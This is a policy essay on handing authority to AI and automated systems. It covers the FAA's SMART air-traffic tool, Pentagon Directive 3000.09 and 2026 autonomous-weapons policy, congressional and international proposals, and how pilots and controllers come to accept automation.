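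Three companies competed to build the system: the French aerospace group Thales, the American software firm Palantir, and Air Space Intelligence, a smaller company whose software already helps Alaska Airlines dispatchers plan flights. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that Thales and Air Space Intelligence said the project would not replace controllers in the second-by-second decisions that keep aircraft safe. Duffy, who was also asking Congress for $6 billion to $10 billion for AI in air traffic control, answered "hell no" to the idea of AI replacing a controller.

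On June 16, FAA adviser Steve Fulton promised a "bounded introduction" of SMART, limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, and said that the agency still had to define key functions, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). Only six days later, the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence for a 12-year, $875 million contract. The contract covers both SMART and the system it runs on, Flow Management Data and Services, which is the new data system for the FAA's national Command Center, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

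SMART went into use on September 21, 13 weeks after the award, in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. According to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), Airlines for America, the big carriers' trade association, praised SMART, while the controllers' union said it had played no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation. A week before the launch, Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy*. Chemello (2026) reported in *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* that full nationwide use was expected in 2028. According to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami followed Washington. On November 10 the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that control en-route traffic.

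An AI recommendation passes through several people before it affects a flight. Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and forward recommendations to the Command Center in Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for separation. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reports the FAA's position that controllers make every final choice. The two accounts differ on who makes the final decision, which is important because a controller may be free to refuse a turn that would bring two aircraft together but not a traffic plan that a manager has accepted.

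### What the first results show

The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between September 21 and November 10, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of more than 45,000 nationwide. BigGo Finance values the fuel at just under $345 a flight. At that rate, SMART would have to reroute about 580 flights a day, or 1.3 percent of traffic, for fuel savings alone to match the contract's average annual cost of $73 million. The comparison is rough because the airlines keep the savings, passengers' time also has value, and the contract buys more than SMART.

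The average covers only flights that SMART helped to reroute. It leaves out flights delayed because a rerouted one took their place in a queue, and it doesn't show how many recommendations specialists rejected as wrong. A better test would compare total delay on similar days with and without SMART, or use SMART at only some centres for a few months. The easiest comparison would have been with centres that did not yet have SMART, but the national expansion ruled that out.

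Much of the criticism concerns the order of events. In an October 9 letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers wrote that they understood a 90-day evaluation would come before national use. The expansion came on day 50. They asked whether the FAA had completed its formal safety assessment, how the evaluation's success would be measured, and whether controllers could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it. They also said several sources had told them that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all.

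In the letter, the lawmakers also cited White House guidance that classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its effects, have that assessment independently reviewed, and train the AI's operators. The guidance applies when an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect safety, so it can cover a system that has no authority. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had classified SMART as high-impact and, if it had not, requested the written reasons.

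House Democrats then asked the Government Accountability Office to review how the FAA had assessed the risks, as Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*. On November 24, two dozen of them called SMART "largely untested" and asked for proof of its validation by November 30, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. They also mentioned reports that staff may have been punished for warning about safety. The FAA said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. Duffy has described SMART as essentially "dumb AI" and says controllers are in charge.

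Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the country for nearly five hours. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the software does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. There had also been an outage on the day of the launch, after a circuit failed in Philadelphia and a construction crew cut the backup line. Better planning software cannot prevent failures like these, and may make them more disruptive if staff come to depend on it.

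None of this shows that SMART is unsafe. Several people can stop a bad recommendation, and a mistake would usually cause delay. But a mistake could also send too many aircraft into one sector, so the FAA's evidence should show how well SMART predicts sector loads during storms and when data is missing. Without published tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency checked this.

### The American and European routes

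The FAA put an advisory tool into national use within months but has published no target date for giving a machine authority over aircraft separation. Europe's ATM Master Plan, by contrast, describes in detail how authority could pass to machines and spreads the work over two decades.

| European level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Gathers and prepares information | Makes every decision |
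| 1, decision support | Offers options | Chooses and carries out |
| 2, resolution support | Proposes the best solution and carries it out once accepted | Accepts it or chooses another |
| 3, conditional automation | Chooses and acts | Supervises and can override |
| 4, confined automation | Makes all decisions within set limits | Steps in when the software reaches those limits |
| 5, full automation | Does everything | No operator |

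Authority would pass to the software between levels 2 and 3, when it can act without a human accepting its proposal first. The 2025 edition of the plan sets deployment objectives for 2035 and a full vision for 2045, and the higher levels of automation are expected towards the end of that period. These dates are planning targets, and a level 3 system would still need approval before it could be switched on.

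European law also treats planning and separation differently. Under rules from 2023, EASA must certify equipment that supports the separation of aircraft, while flow-management equipment generally needs only a statement that it complies with the requirements. A European version of SMART could therefore start under the lighter procedure, but it would need a certificate if its makers adapted it to resolve conflicts within a sector.

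Europe's approach gives engineers and regulators a shared definition of the next step. But it is slow, because dozens of national providers and authorities have to act, and a useful tool may arrive years late. In the United States, one agency runs the whole network, so the American approach produces operational experience much sooner, but the agency can also expand a tool before outsiders have seen the evidence. With no published end point, each small extension can look like a continuation of the last.

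### When planning advice becomes authority

Software already has some authority over departure times. When too many flights are planned through a piece of European airspace, a flow manager at Eurocontrol decides to limit the traffic, and a computer then assigns each affected flight a take-off slot. The flight may leave from 5 minutes before its slot to 10 minutes after. In the United States, software similarly assigns delayed departure times once the Command Center has started a ground delay programme.

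SMART would have more authority if it could start such a measure itself. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* requires staff to consider less restrictive measures before a national ground stop and, if there is time, to confer with the affected facilities and airlines. If SMART's forecast could trigger the stop automatically, the software would also be deciding whether a less restrictive measure was enough. The consequences would mostly be economic, since the aircraft would still be on the ground.

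The more dangerous step would be to let SMART change the route of an aircraft in flight. SMART would not have that authority if it only sent recommendations to a controller's screen and the controller could reject them without a manager's permission. It would have that authority if it sent new routes straight to the cockpit, because the pilot would have to treat them as clearances even though no controller had accepted them. The same would be true if a rule sent each route after 30 seconds unless the controller objected, even if the FAA still called SMART advisory and the controller still had formal responsibility for separation.

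Regulators can set that boundary in advance. SMART's approval could state that if an update lets the system's output set a departure time or reach a pilot without a named person accepting it, the updated version counts as a new system and needs its own safety case and test period.

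## Getting approval within armed forces and between states

The U.S. Department of Defense already requires fresh approval for a weapon when an update is large enough to make it count as new. The rule is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets out how the American armed forces approve weapons that choose their own targets. The directive does not ban such weapons. When the 2023 revision came out, a Pentagon official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

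The directive does not require a human in the loop either. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a commander can meet that standard by studying an area and then releasing a weapon that picks its own targets there. In the NOTUS news article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is true in the sense that a person decides to switch the weapon on, but the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that does not need a person to approve each target.

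### Which weapons need senior approval

Most weapons go through ordinary purchasing procedures without a special review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and three kinds of autonomous system, mostly defensive ones, from this review. The table applies the directive's rules to some typical cases.

| Weapon | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at tanks that an operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
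| Supervised automatic gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | No | It defends people against attacks that are very fast or very numerous |
| Supervised automatic gun that protects an uncrewed patrol boat on deployment | No | It defends a remotely piloted or autonomous craft |
| Automatic jammer that disables enemy drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |
| Drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks them | Yes | It selects targets for attack |
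| Automatic gun that fires at people who approach a base | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | The directive excludes mines |

The exemption for defending ships and bases follows the argument from speed. It covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave people too little time for each decision, and applies only if an operator can intervene and the targets are "materiel", meaning equipment. Militaries generally count a crewed aircraft as equipment, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The exemption depends on a weapon's purpose, not on how much harm its mistakes could do. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

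The exemption from senior review for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, but one whose software could choose targets is exempt if the armed forces never intend to use it that way. The directive requires commanders to get senior approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would need review. Enforcing this depends on somebody noticing the change, which may be only a new setting or a different order to the crew.

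Software that only proposes targets is also exempt from the review if it isn't part of a weapon system. This appears to exempt the Maven targeting platform, even if it helps plan many strikes. By contrast, a small drone that selected a single tank as a target on its own would need approval from three senior officials before the military could field it.

### Who signs, and on what evidence

Senior officials must approve a weapon twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer, must all approve it. Before fielding, the same officials must all approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Engineers can do early research without this approval, since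 formal development starts only after a preliminary design review. Any operational use counts as fielding and requires the second approval, even if the weapon is called a prototype.

| Subject | Evidence before development | Evidence before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and doctrine |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon will finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | Tests of performance in realistic conditions |
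| Risk of failure | The design reduces the likelihood and the consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans that include enemy interference | Results, and proof that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it sets no error rate and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable for each weapon. A single rate would make little sense for both a missile interceptor at sea and a drone near a town. But without any stated rate, outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon was approved because it performed well or because officials badly needed it.

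Everyone who signs approvals works for the Pentagon, and so does the group that advises them, whose members must be government employees or serving officers. The FAA also oversees itself, but the Pentagon's evidence is usually secret, so independent engineers cannot check it for errors.

Frequent updates are hard to fit into this procedure. A weapon needs two new reviews if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The same directive calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly. Suppose an enemy starts covering its trucks with a new kind of netting, and engineers retrain a drone's software in a week. Someone must decide whether this is a routine correction or a substantial change. The drone would be out of date before it was approved if every retraining needed six signatures, but if none did,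 a year of small changes could leave it running software that no senior official had ever reviewed.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

Little is publicly known about how the procedure has worked. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reported that no part of the Pentagon had tried to get a weapon through the senior review. CSIS took this as proof that the review was demanding. It could also mean that the armed forces did not want such weapons, or that they designed their weapons to qualify as semi-autonomous. When asked later that year which weapons had gone through the review, the Pentagon declined to comment on any particular one, according to DefenseScoop's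 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Congress has since written three reporting requirements into law, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver. The waiver notice must be unclassified but can have a secret annex. The commentary recommends a further notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon first expected, because an urgent exception could otherwise go on for years.

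### The changes of 2026

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). This did not amend Directive 3000.09, but it removed another possible restraint. The directive is policy, not law, so a use could break it and still be lawful. A supplier that had accepted the new terms could not object to that use under its contract. Anthropic, which wanted to be able to make such objections, refused the terms. Hegseth's AI strategy of the same date also ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

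On June 5, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The stated reasons are to keep the policy current as AI rapidly improves and to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and these could conflict. The memorandum also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Annual reviews make sense for a technology that has changed so much since 2023, but they also give officials a chance each year to loosen the rules.

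Senator Ruben Gallego replied a week later with six questions to be answered by June 26. He warned that enemies might provoke friendly fire, and asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office developing such systems, had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes NSPM-11 as reversing several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. Gallego had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him in the week after his letter.

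Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and later co-wrote the automation bias experiment with Kahn, was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. An army has good reason to reject a weapon that might attack its own troops, but that incentive protects foreign civilians less well. Horowitz also wanted Congress to put into law the human role in decisions on the use of force.

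The 90 days ended on September 3. No rewritten directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Pentagon could have finished a new version without publishing it, but it would be legally required to brief the defence committees within 30 days. Anyone judging an American proposal would need to confirm with the Pentagon which version applies before relying on the exemptions above.

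On September 30 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants to combine buying weapons with operating them, so that troops and engineers can adapt equipment quickly. The command needs legislation, and the Pentagon aims to establish it by October 1, 2027.

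A Pentagon memorandum of November 30 set the next deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Instructions to the armed forces and new career fields in robotics were due by December 4, talks with Congress about the command's powers by December 31, and the Pentagon's choice of commander by January 7. According to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

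None of this gives a weapon authority over targets, but an organisation that both buys and uses autonomous weapons would have strong reasons to want them approved quickly. It would also adapt them so often that the question of which updates are substantial would come up constantly. The current directive gives Special Operations Command the same duties to test weapons and submit them for review as the Army or Navy. A rewritten directive would need to give the new command those duties too.

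Hegseth has also tried to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons, most recently with the guidance covered in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Much of that equipment defends bases and would be exempt from senior review, so delays in approving it are weak evidence that the review of offensive weapons is too slow.

### What Congress would add

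The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on June 10. The draft largely follows a proposal by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Liang says the draft mostly endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons, but would turn some rules that officials can currently change on their own into binding requirements.

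| Clause | What the Senate draft would require | What the 2023 directive already requires |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Human operators can supervise the system and receive adequate monitoring data | Clear feedback on the system's status, but no operator supervision of every autonomous weapon |
| Termination | A way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control | Clear procedures for switching functions off; a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or ask |
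| Records | Stored data and logic for the selection of targets | Technology that relevant staff can audit, but no explicit record of each selection |
| Incidents | A central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Monitoring after fielding, but no central repository |
| Review and testing | The senior review becomes law, and the independent test office must check performance against an adapting enemy | The same review as policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite |
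| Nuclear weapons | No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate | No specific rule |

The supervision clause could have the largest effect, depending on its final wording. If the law required working supervision throughout an attack, it would rule out weapons that search for targets while out of radio contact. If it only required equipment that allows supervision when a link exists, it could permit such weapons.

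Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would bar an uncrewed weapon that lost communications from choosing any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could still finish an attack on a vehicle its pilot had marked, and the argument from jamming justifies no more than that. The bill would also make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to it. That would settle who is liable in the case of the scattered tank formation. But it could also make the commander a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a fault in the software, so the record should name other people as well.

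Records of target selection would have helped after Minab, because the public still depends on anonymous officials to learn what Maven recommended. Such records would be of limited use without a rule on who may read them. The repository would help only if someone acted on its reports. Exercises revealed a fault in how the Patriot identified friendly aircraft, but nobody acted on the finding.

The draft also gives the Pentagon's independent test office more work while its resources are shrinking. Liang reports that the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address the existing waiver. A court or a Pentagon lawyer might have to decide whether the deputy secretary could still set the review aside.

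Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the draft defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does, so "ultimate human responsibility" is compatible with the weapon carrying out each attack without a human in the loop. The draft would also have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding the skills of its troops, as Bainbridge found automation doing to plant operators.

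The House text is less detailed and would leave most of the specifics to the Pentagon. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year, compared with 90 days in NSPM-11, and to include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and terminates a use of force. The advantage of this approach is that engineers and officers can adjust a policy much faster than Congress can amend a law. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) argues instead for putting robust limits into the 2027 bill itself. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which a detailed law would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed it.

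Neither the House nor the Senate version was law in early December. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate had only its committee's version. Each chamber released a new version on December 8, but they still had differences to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

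### How other states handle approval

Britain has a policy similar to the American one but less specific about who must approve a weapon. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence accepted AI in weapons but insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in any that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a set of rules issued in 2024, required each part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. The British rules cover AI throughout defence, so they can apply to a planning tool that the American directive leaves out, but they have no equivalent of the American two-stage review with three named signatories.

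A House of Lords committee criticised the British approach in a 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, partly because the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined to adopt one. A definition can go out of date, and it can give opponents a basis for banning something useful. But without one, officials can't easily tell which projects need extra scrutiny, and Parliament cannot ask how many such projects there are.

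China has published no comparable approval procedure, so outsiders know its position mainly from diplomacy. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A paper it submitted that year gave such weapons five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point, nobody can terminate them, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing, because an army could exempt any drone by adding an off switch. In 2022 China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones, but its description of the unacceptable kind was similarly narrow.

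Israel has argued in international talks that the existing law of war is sufficient, and it has not published a procedure like the American one. As a result, outsiders in the dispute over Lavender had no earlier public document to compare with the military's account of its rules.

Of these four states, the United States has published the most detailed procedure, even though it buys autonomous weapons on a large scale. Opponents can use the published procedure to point to gaps and exemptions. It does not prove that American practice is more careful than anyone else's, because the review results are secret.

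### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines.

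In 2023 the convention's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty. The group's draft described the weapons as ones that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". This wording helped the talks continue, but it left open whether a commander's decision to release a weapon is enough to meet the requirement. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

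The experts had to report to a review conference of the convention in November 2026. The conference decides by consensus, so a single member can block a new protocol, and Russia has long opposed one. Even a protocol adopted there could not bind any state before May 2027, because protocols take effect six months after twenty states consent to them. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

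The UN General Assembly votes by majority and has moved further.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up consultations in New York |
| November 2025 (disarmament committee) | 156 | 5 | 8 | Urged the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to negotiations |

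The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but joined Russia in voting against the 2025 one. China abstained in 2023. The large majorities show that most governments want international rules, but the resolutions are not binding, and governments that voted for more talks have not promised to accept a particular ban. The General Assembly could also start treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No state with nuclear weapons joined that treaty, and states with autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a treaty on them.

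The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has made the most widely discussed proposal for a treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the number of attacks. It would allow their use only where civilians are absent, and it would require human supervisors with time to intervene. These rules would probably still allow a ship's gun to fire at missiles in open water, but they would ban a drone that searched a town for soldiers, even if its error rate were very low.

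### What Trump and Xi put in writing

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no definitions or inspections, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could quote the other.

Trump and Xi put less in writing when they discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks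 included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but if a Chinese drone attacked a ship next year without a human decision, Washington could not point to an agreed sentence that China had broken. Beijing would have the same problem with an American drone. The word "involved" could also mean anything from approving each target to switching a weapon on.

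A more practical result came after an earlier summit, in September, when the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In the example of two drone fleets that keep returning each other's fire, such a channel could help the commanders stop after the first exchange. It would have to connect them within seconds or minutes, and both would need the technical means to order their fleets to cease fire. A diplomatic channel that takes a day to get an answer could still prevent a second incident.

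### Treaty, national policy or limits on nuclear use

Supporters of a binding treaty argue that each army may prefer to keep people in control but fear losing to one that does not, and that a shared rule would let them all keep people in control. A treaty is also harder to change than a policy. Between January and June 2026, the American government changed its terms for AI suppliers and ordered a new directive without a vote in Congress, whereas a state must give a year's notice to leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

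The main difficulty with a treaty on autonomous weapons is verifying compliance, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect the software and orders that make a drone autonomous. Inspectors would need access to code, settings and records of attacks, which armies guard closely. A treaty could instead ban categories of weapons that leave visible evidence, such as those that target people. Even then, investigators who found a body would often be unable to tell whether a pilot or a program had chosen the target.

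Earlier weapons treaties have had mixed results. In 1995 states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, under the convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. But few armies depended on such lasers, while many now see autonomous drones as central to their plans. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines greatly reduced their use, including by some countries that never joined. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Treaties can change what armies consider normal, but they are weakest when a member believes its survival depends on the weapon.

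Supporters of national policy alone argue that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine carries them out, and that a new treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it. National rules can also be much more detailed than a treaty is likely to be. Directive 3000.09, for example, specifies which officials must see which test results. A state can also revise its own rules when it finds a new danger in testing. If Arkin is right that machines could one day make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers, a permanent ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

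Other states cannot rely on national policy. An adversary cannot check a secret American review and knows that one official can waive it. The policy therefore does little to ease an arms race, even if the Pentagon follows it strictly. Congress could reduce this weakness by making the rules law and publishing summaries of the reviews, including, for example, the number of weapons approved and rejected each year.

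Limits on AI control of nuclear weapons have the broadest support among the major powers. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and China accepted the principle in Lima. A country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike gives up little by agreeing. Compliance would be as hard to verify as it is for drones, but each side has less reason to cheat because a machine that launched by mistake would bring retaliation on its own country.

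The Senate clause would turn the American promise into law, though only for the decision "to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would allow the manual mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose and, at least on a plain reading, prohibit their automatic mode. They might argue that the automatic mode complies because the president has already made the decision by choosing a response in advance, so the final text should state that a person must decide after the warning arrives.

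The clause does not bar AI from nuclear targeting, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would. Under the clause, software could choose the targets, estimate the casualties and generate the warning of incoming missiles, as long as the president gave the order. A president with six minutes to decide and no independent source of information would have little basis for refusing. A limit on nuclear use would be stronger if it also required a warning from sensors whose data did not pass through the same software, and required an officer to report any doubts about that warning.

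A state can combine these options. It can support a treaty on weapons that target people while applying its own review to other weapons, and it can forbid automatic nuclear launch without waiting for either. The nuclear limit is the easiest to agree on, but it would not have changed anything at Minab or in Gaza, where the disputes concern conventional weapons and software that recommends targets.

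## Winning the consent of operators, suppliers and the public

A handover can pass every formal review and still fail if controllers ignore the program's advice, companies refuse to sell their software for that use, or voters punish the officials who approved it. But people can consent even to a machine that takes the controls from them, as F-16 pilots have shown.

### Why fighter pilots accepted a machine that takes over

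The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots sometimes black out in hard turns, or lose track of their height while concentrating on a target. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and projects its path across it (Niedober et al., 2014). If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives control back to the pilot.

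Unlike Auto-GCAS, which can take control of the aircraft, an older system could only warn pilots to pull up. A former F-16 pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, that its warnings usually came late and were sometimes false. A pilot can ignore a false warning, but a false takeover during a low attack run could ruin the mission or kill the pilot. The engineers of Auto-GCAS therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, staying out of the pilot's way their second, and preventing crashes their third.

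To stay out of the pilot's way, Auto-GCAS waits until roughly a second and a half or less remains to begin a recovery, by which time almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up. If it acted ten seconds before impact, it would interrupt many steep dives that the pilot intended and could easily have ended safely. But waiting so long leaves little margin for error in the map or the measured height, so the system may fail to save some aircraft that a more cautious design would have saved. The engineers accepted that risk because pilots would have switched off a system they found a nuisance.

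Before Auto-GCAS entered service, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied its test pilots in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. The pilots' trust depended on how rarely the system intervened needlessly, whether it pulled up the way a pilot would, and training that demonstrated its reliability. Ho, Sadler and colleagues later interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). These pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, and did not think that an activation damaged a pilot's reputation.

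The U.S. Air Force's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* dates the introduction of Auto-GCAS to September 2014. Two years later, Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, described what was considered the system's fourth confirmed save. By the early 2020s, public counts of pilots saved had passed ten. One of those pilots visited the squadron at Edwards Air Force Base that had tested the system. According to the U.S. Air Force, they met in an auditorium named after a test pilot from the squadron who died in 2001 when a jet without the system flew into the ground.

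Pilots had unusually good reasons to accept this machine. It protects their lives, acts only when they have almost certainly lost control, lets them override it and returns control within seconds. In contrast, a machine that ran a sector would take routine work from controllers who were doing it well. Even pilots set limits on what they will accept. A safety analysis by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not carry a similar system, but that pilots insist on the final say. It adds that the prospect of saving money finally won acceptance for the technology.

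### Controllers and dispatchers

The American controllers' union supports new technology in principle. In April 2026 its president, Nick Daniels, said the union stood "united behind" the government's modernisation plan, because technology would take over more routine work and leave controllers more of the critical work, according to WYSU (2026). Bainbridge's research gives a reason for caution, since people who stop doing routine work get less practice for critical moments. The union had no part in designing or testing SMART, so its general support was not consent to that tool.

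American air traffic controllers cannot legally strike, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 who did in 1981. But controllers can make an AI tool useless by rejecting its recommendations, and the FAA is too short of controllers to replace them easily.

In *Tipping point*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2012) found that air traffic controllers accepted automation that supported their decisions but turned against it once it made the decisions itself. A successful advisory system is therefore weak evidence that the same controllers would accept one that acts on its own.

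Controllers also reject safe advice because they would have solved the problem differently. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) had controllers resolve conflicts in a simulator. The researchers later showed each controller disguised replays of the same conflicts, with solutions they attributed to a computer. Each solution was actually either the controller's own earlier one or a colleague's. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, though they sometimes rejected even those.

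Designers could use this finding to make software imitate its user, but a program that only copied a controller could not improve on that controller's plans. High acceptance can also be a sign of automation bias. Before blaming rejections on controllers' attitudes, a manager should check how many of the rejected recommendations were worse than what the controllers did instead.

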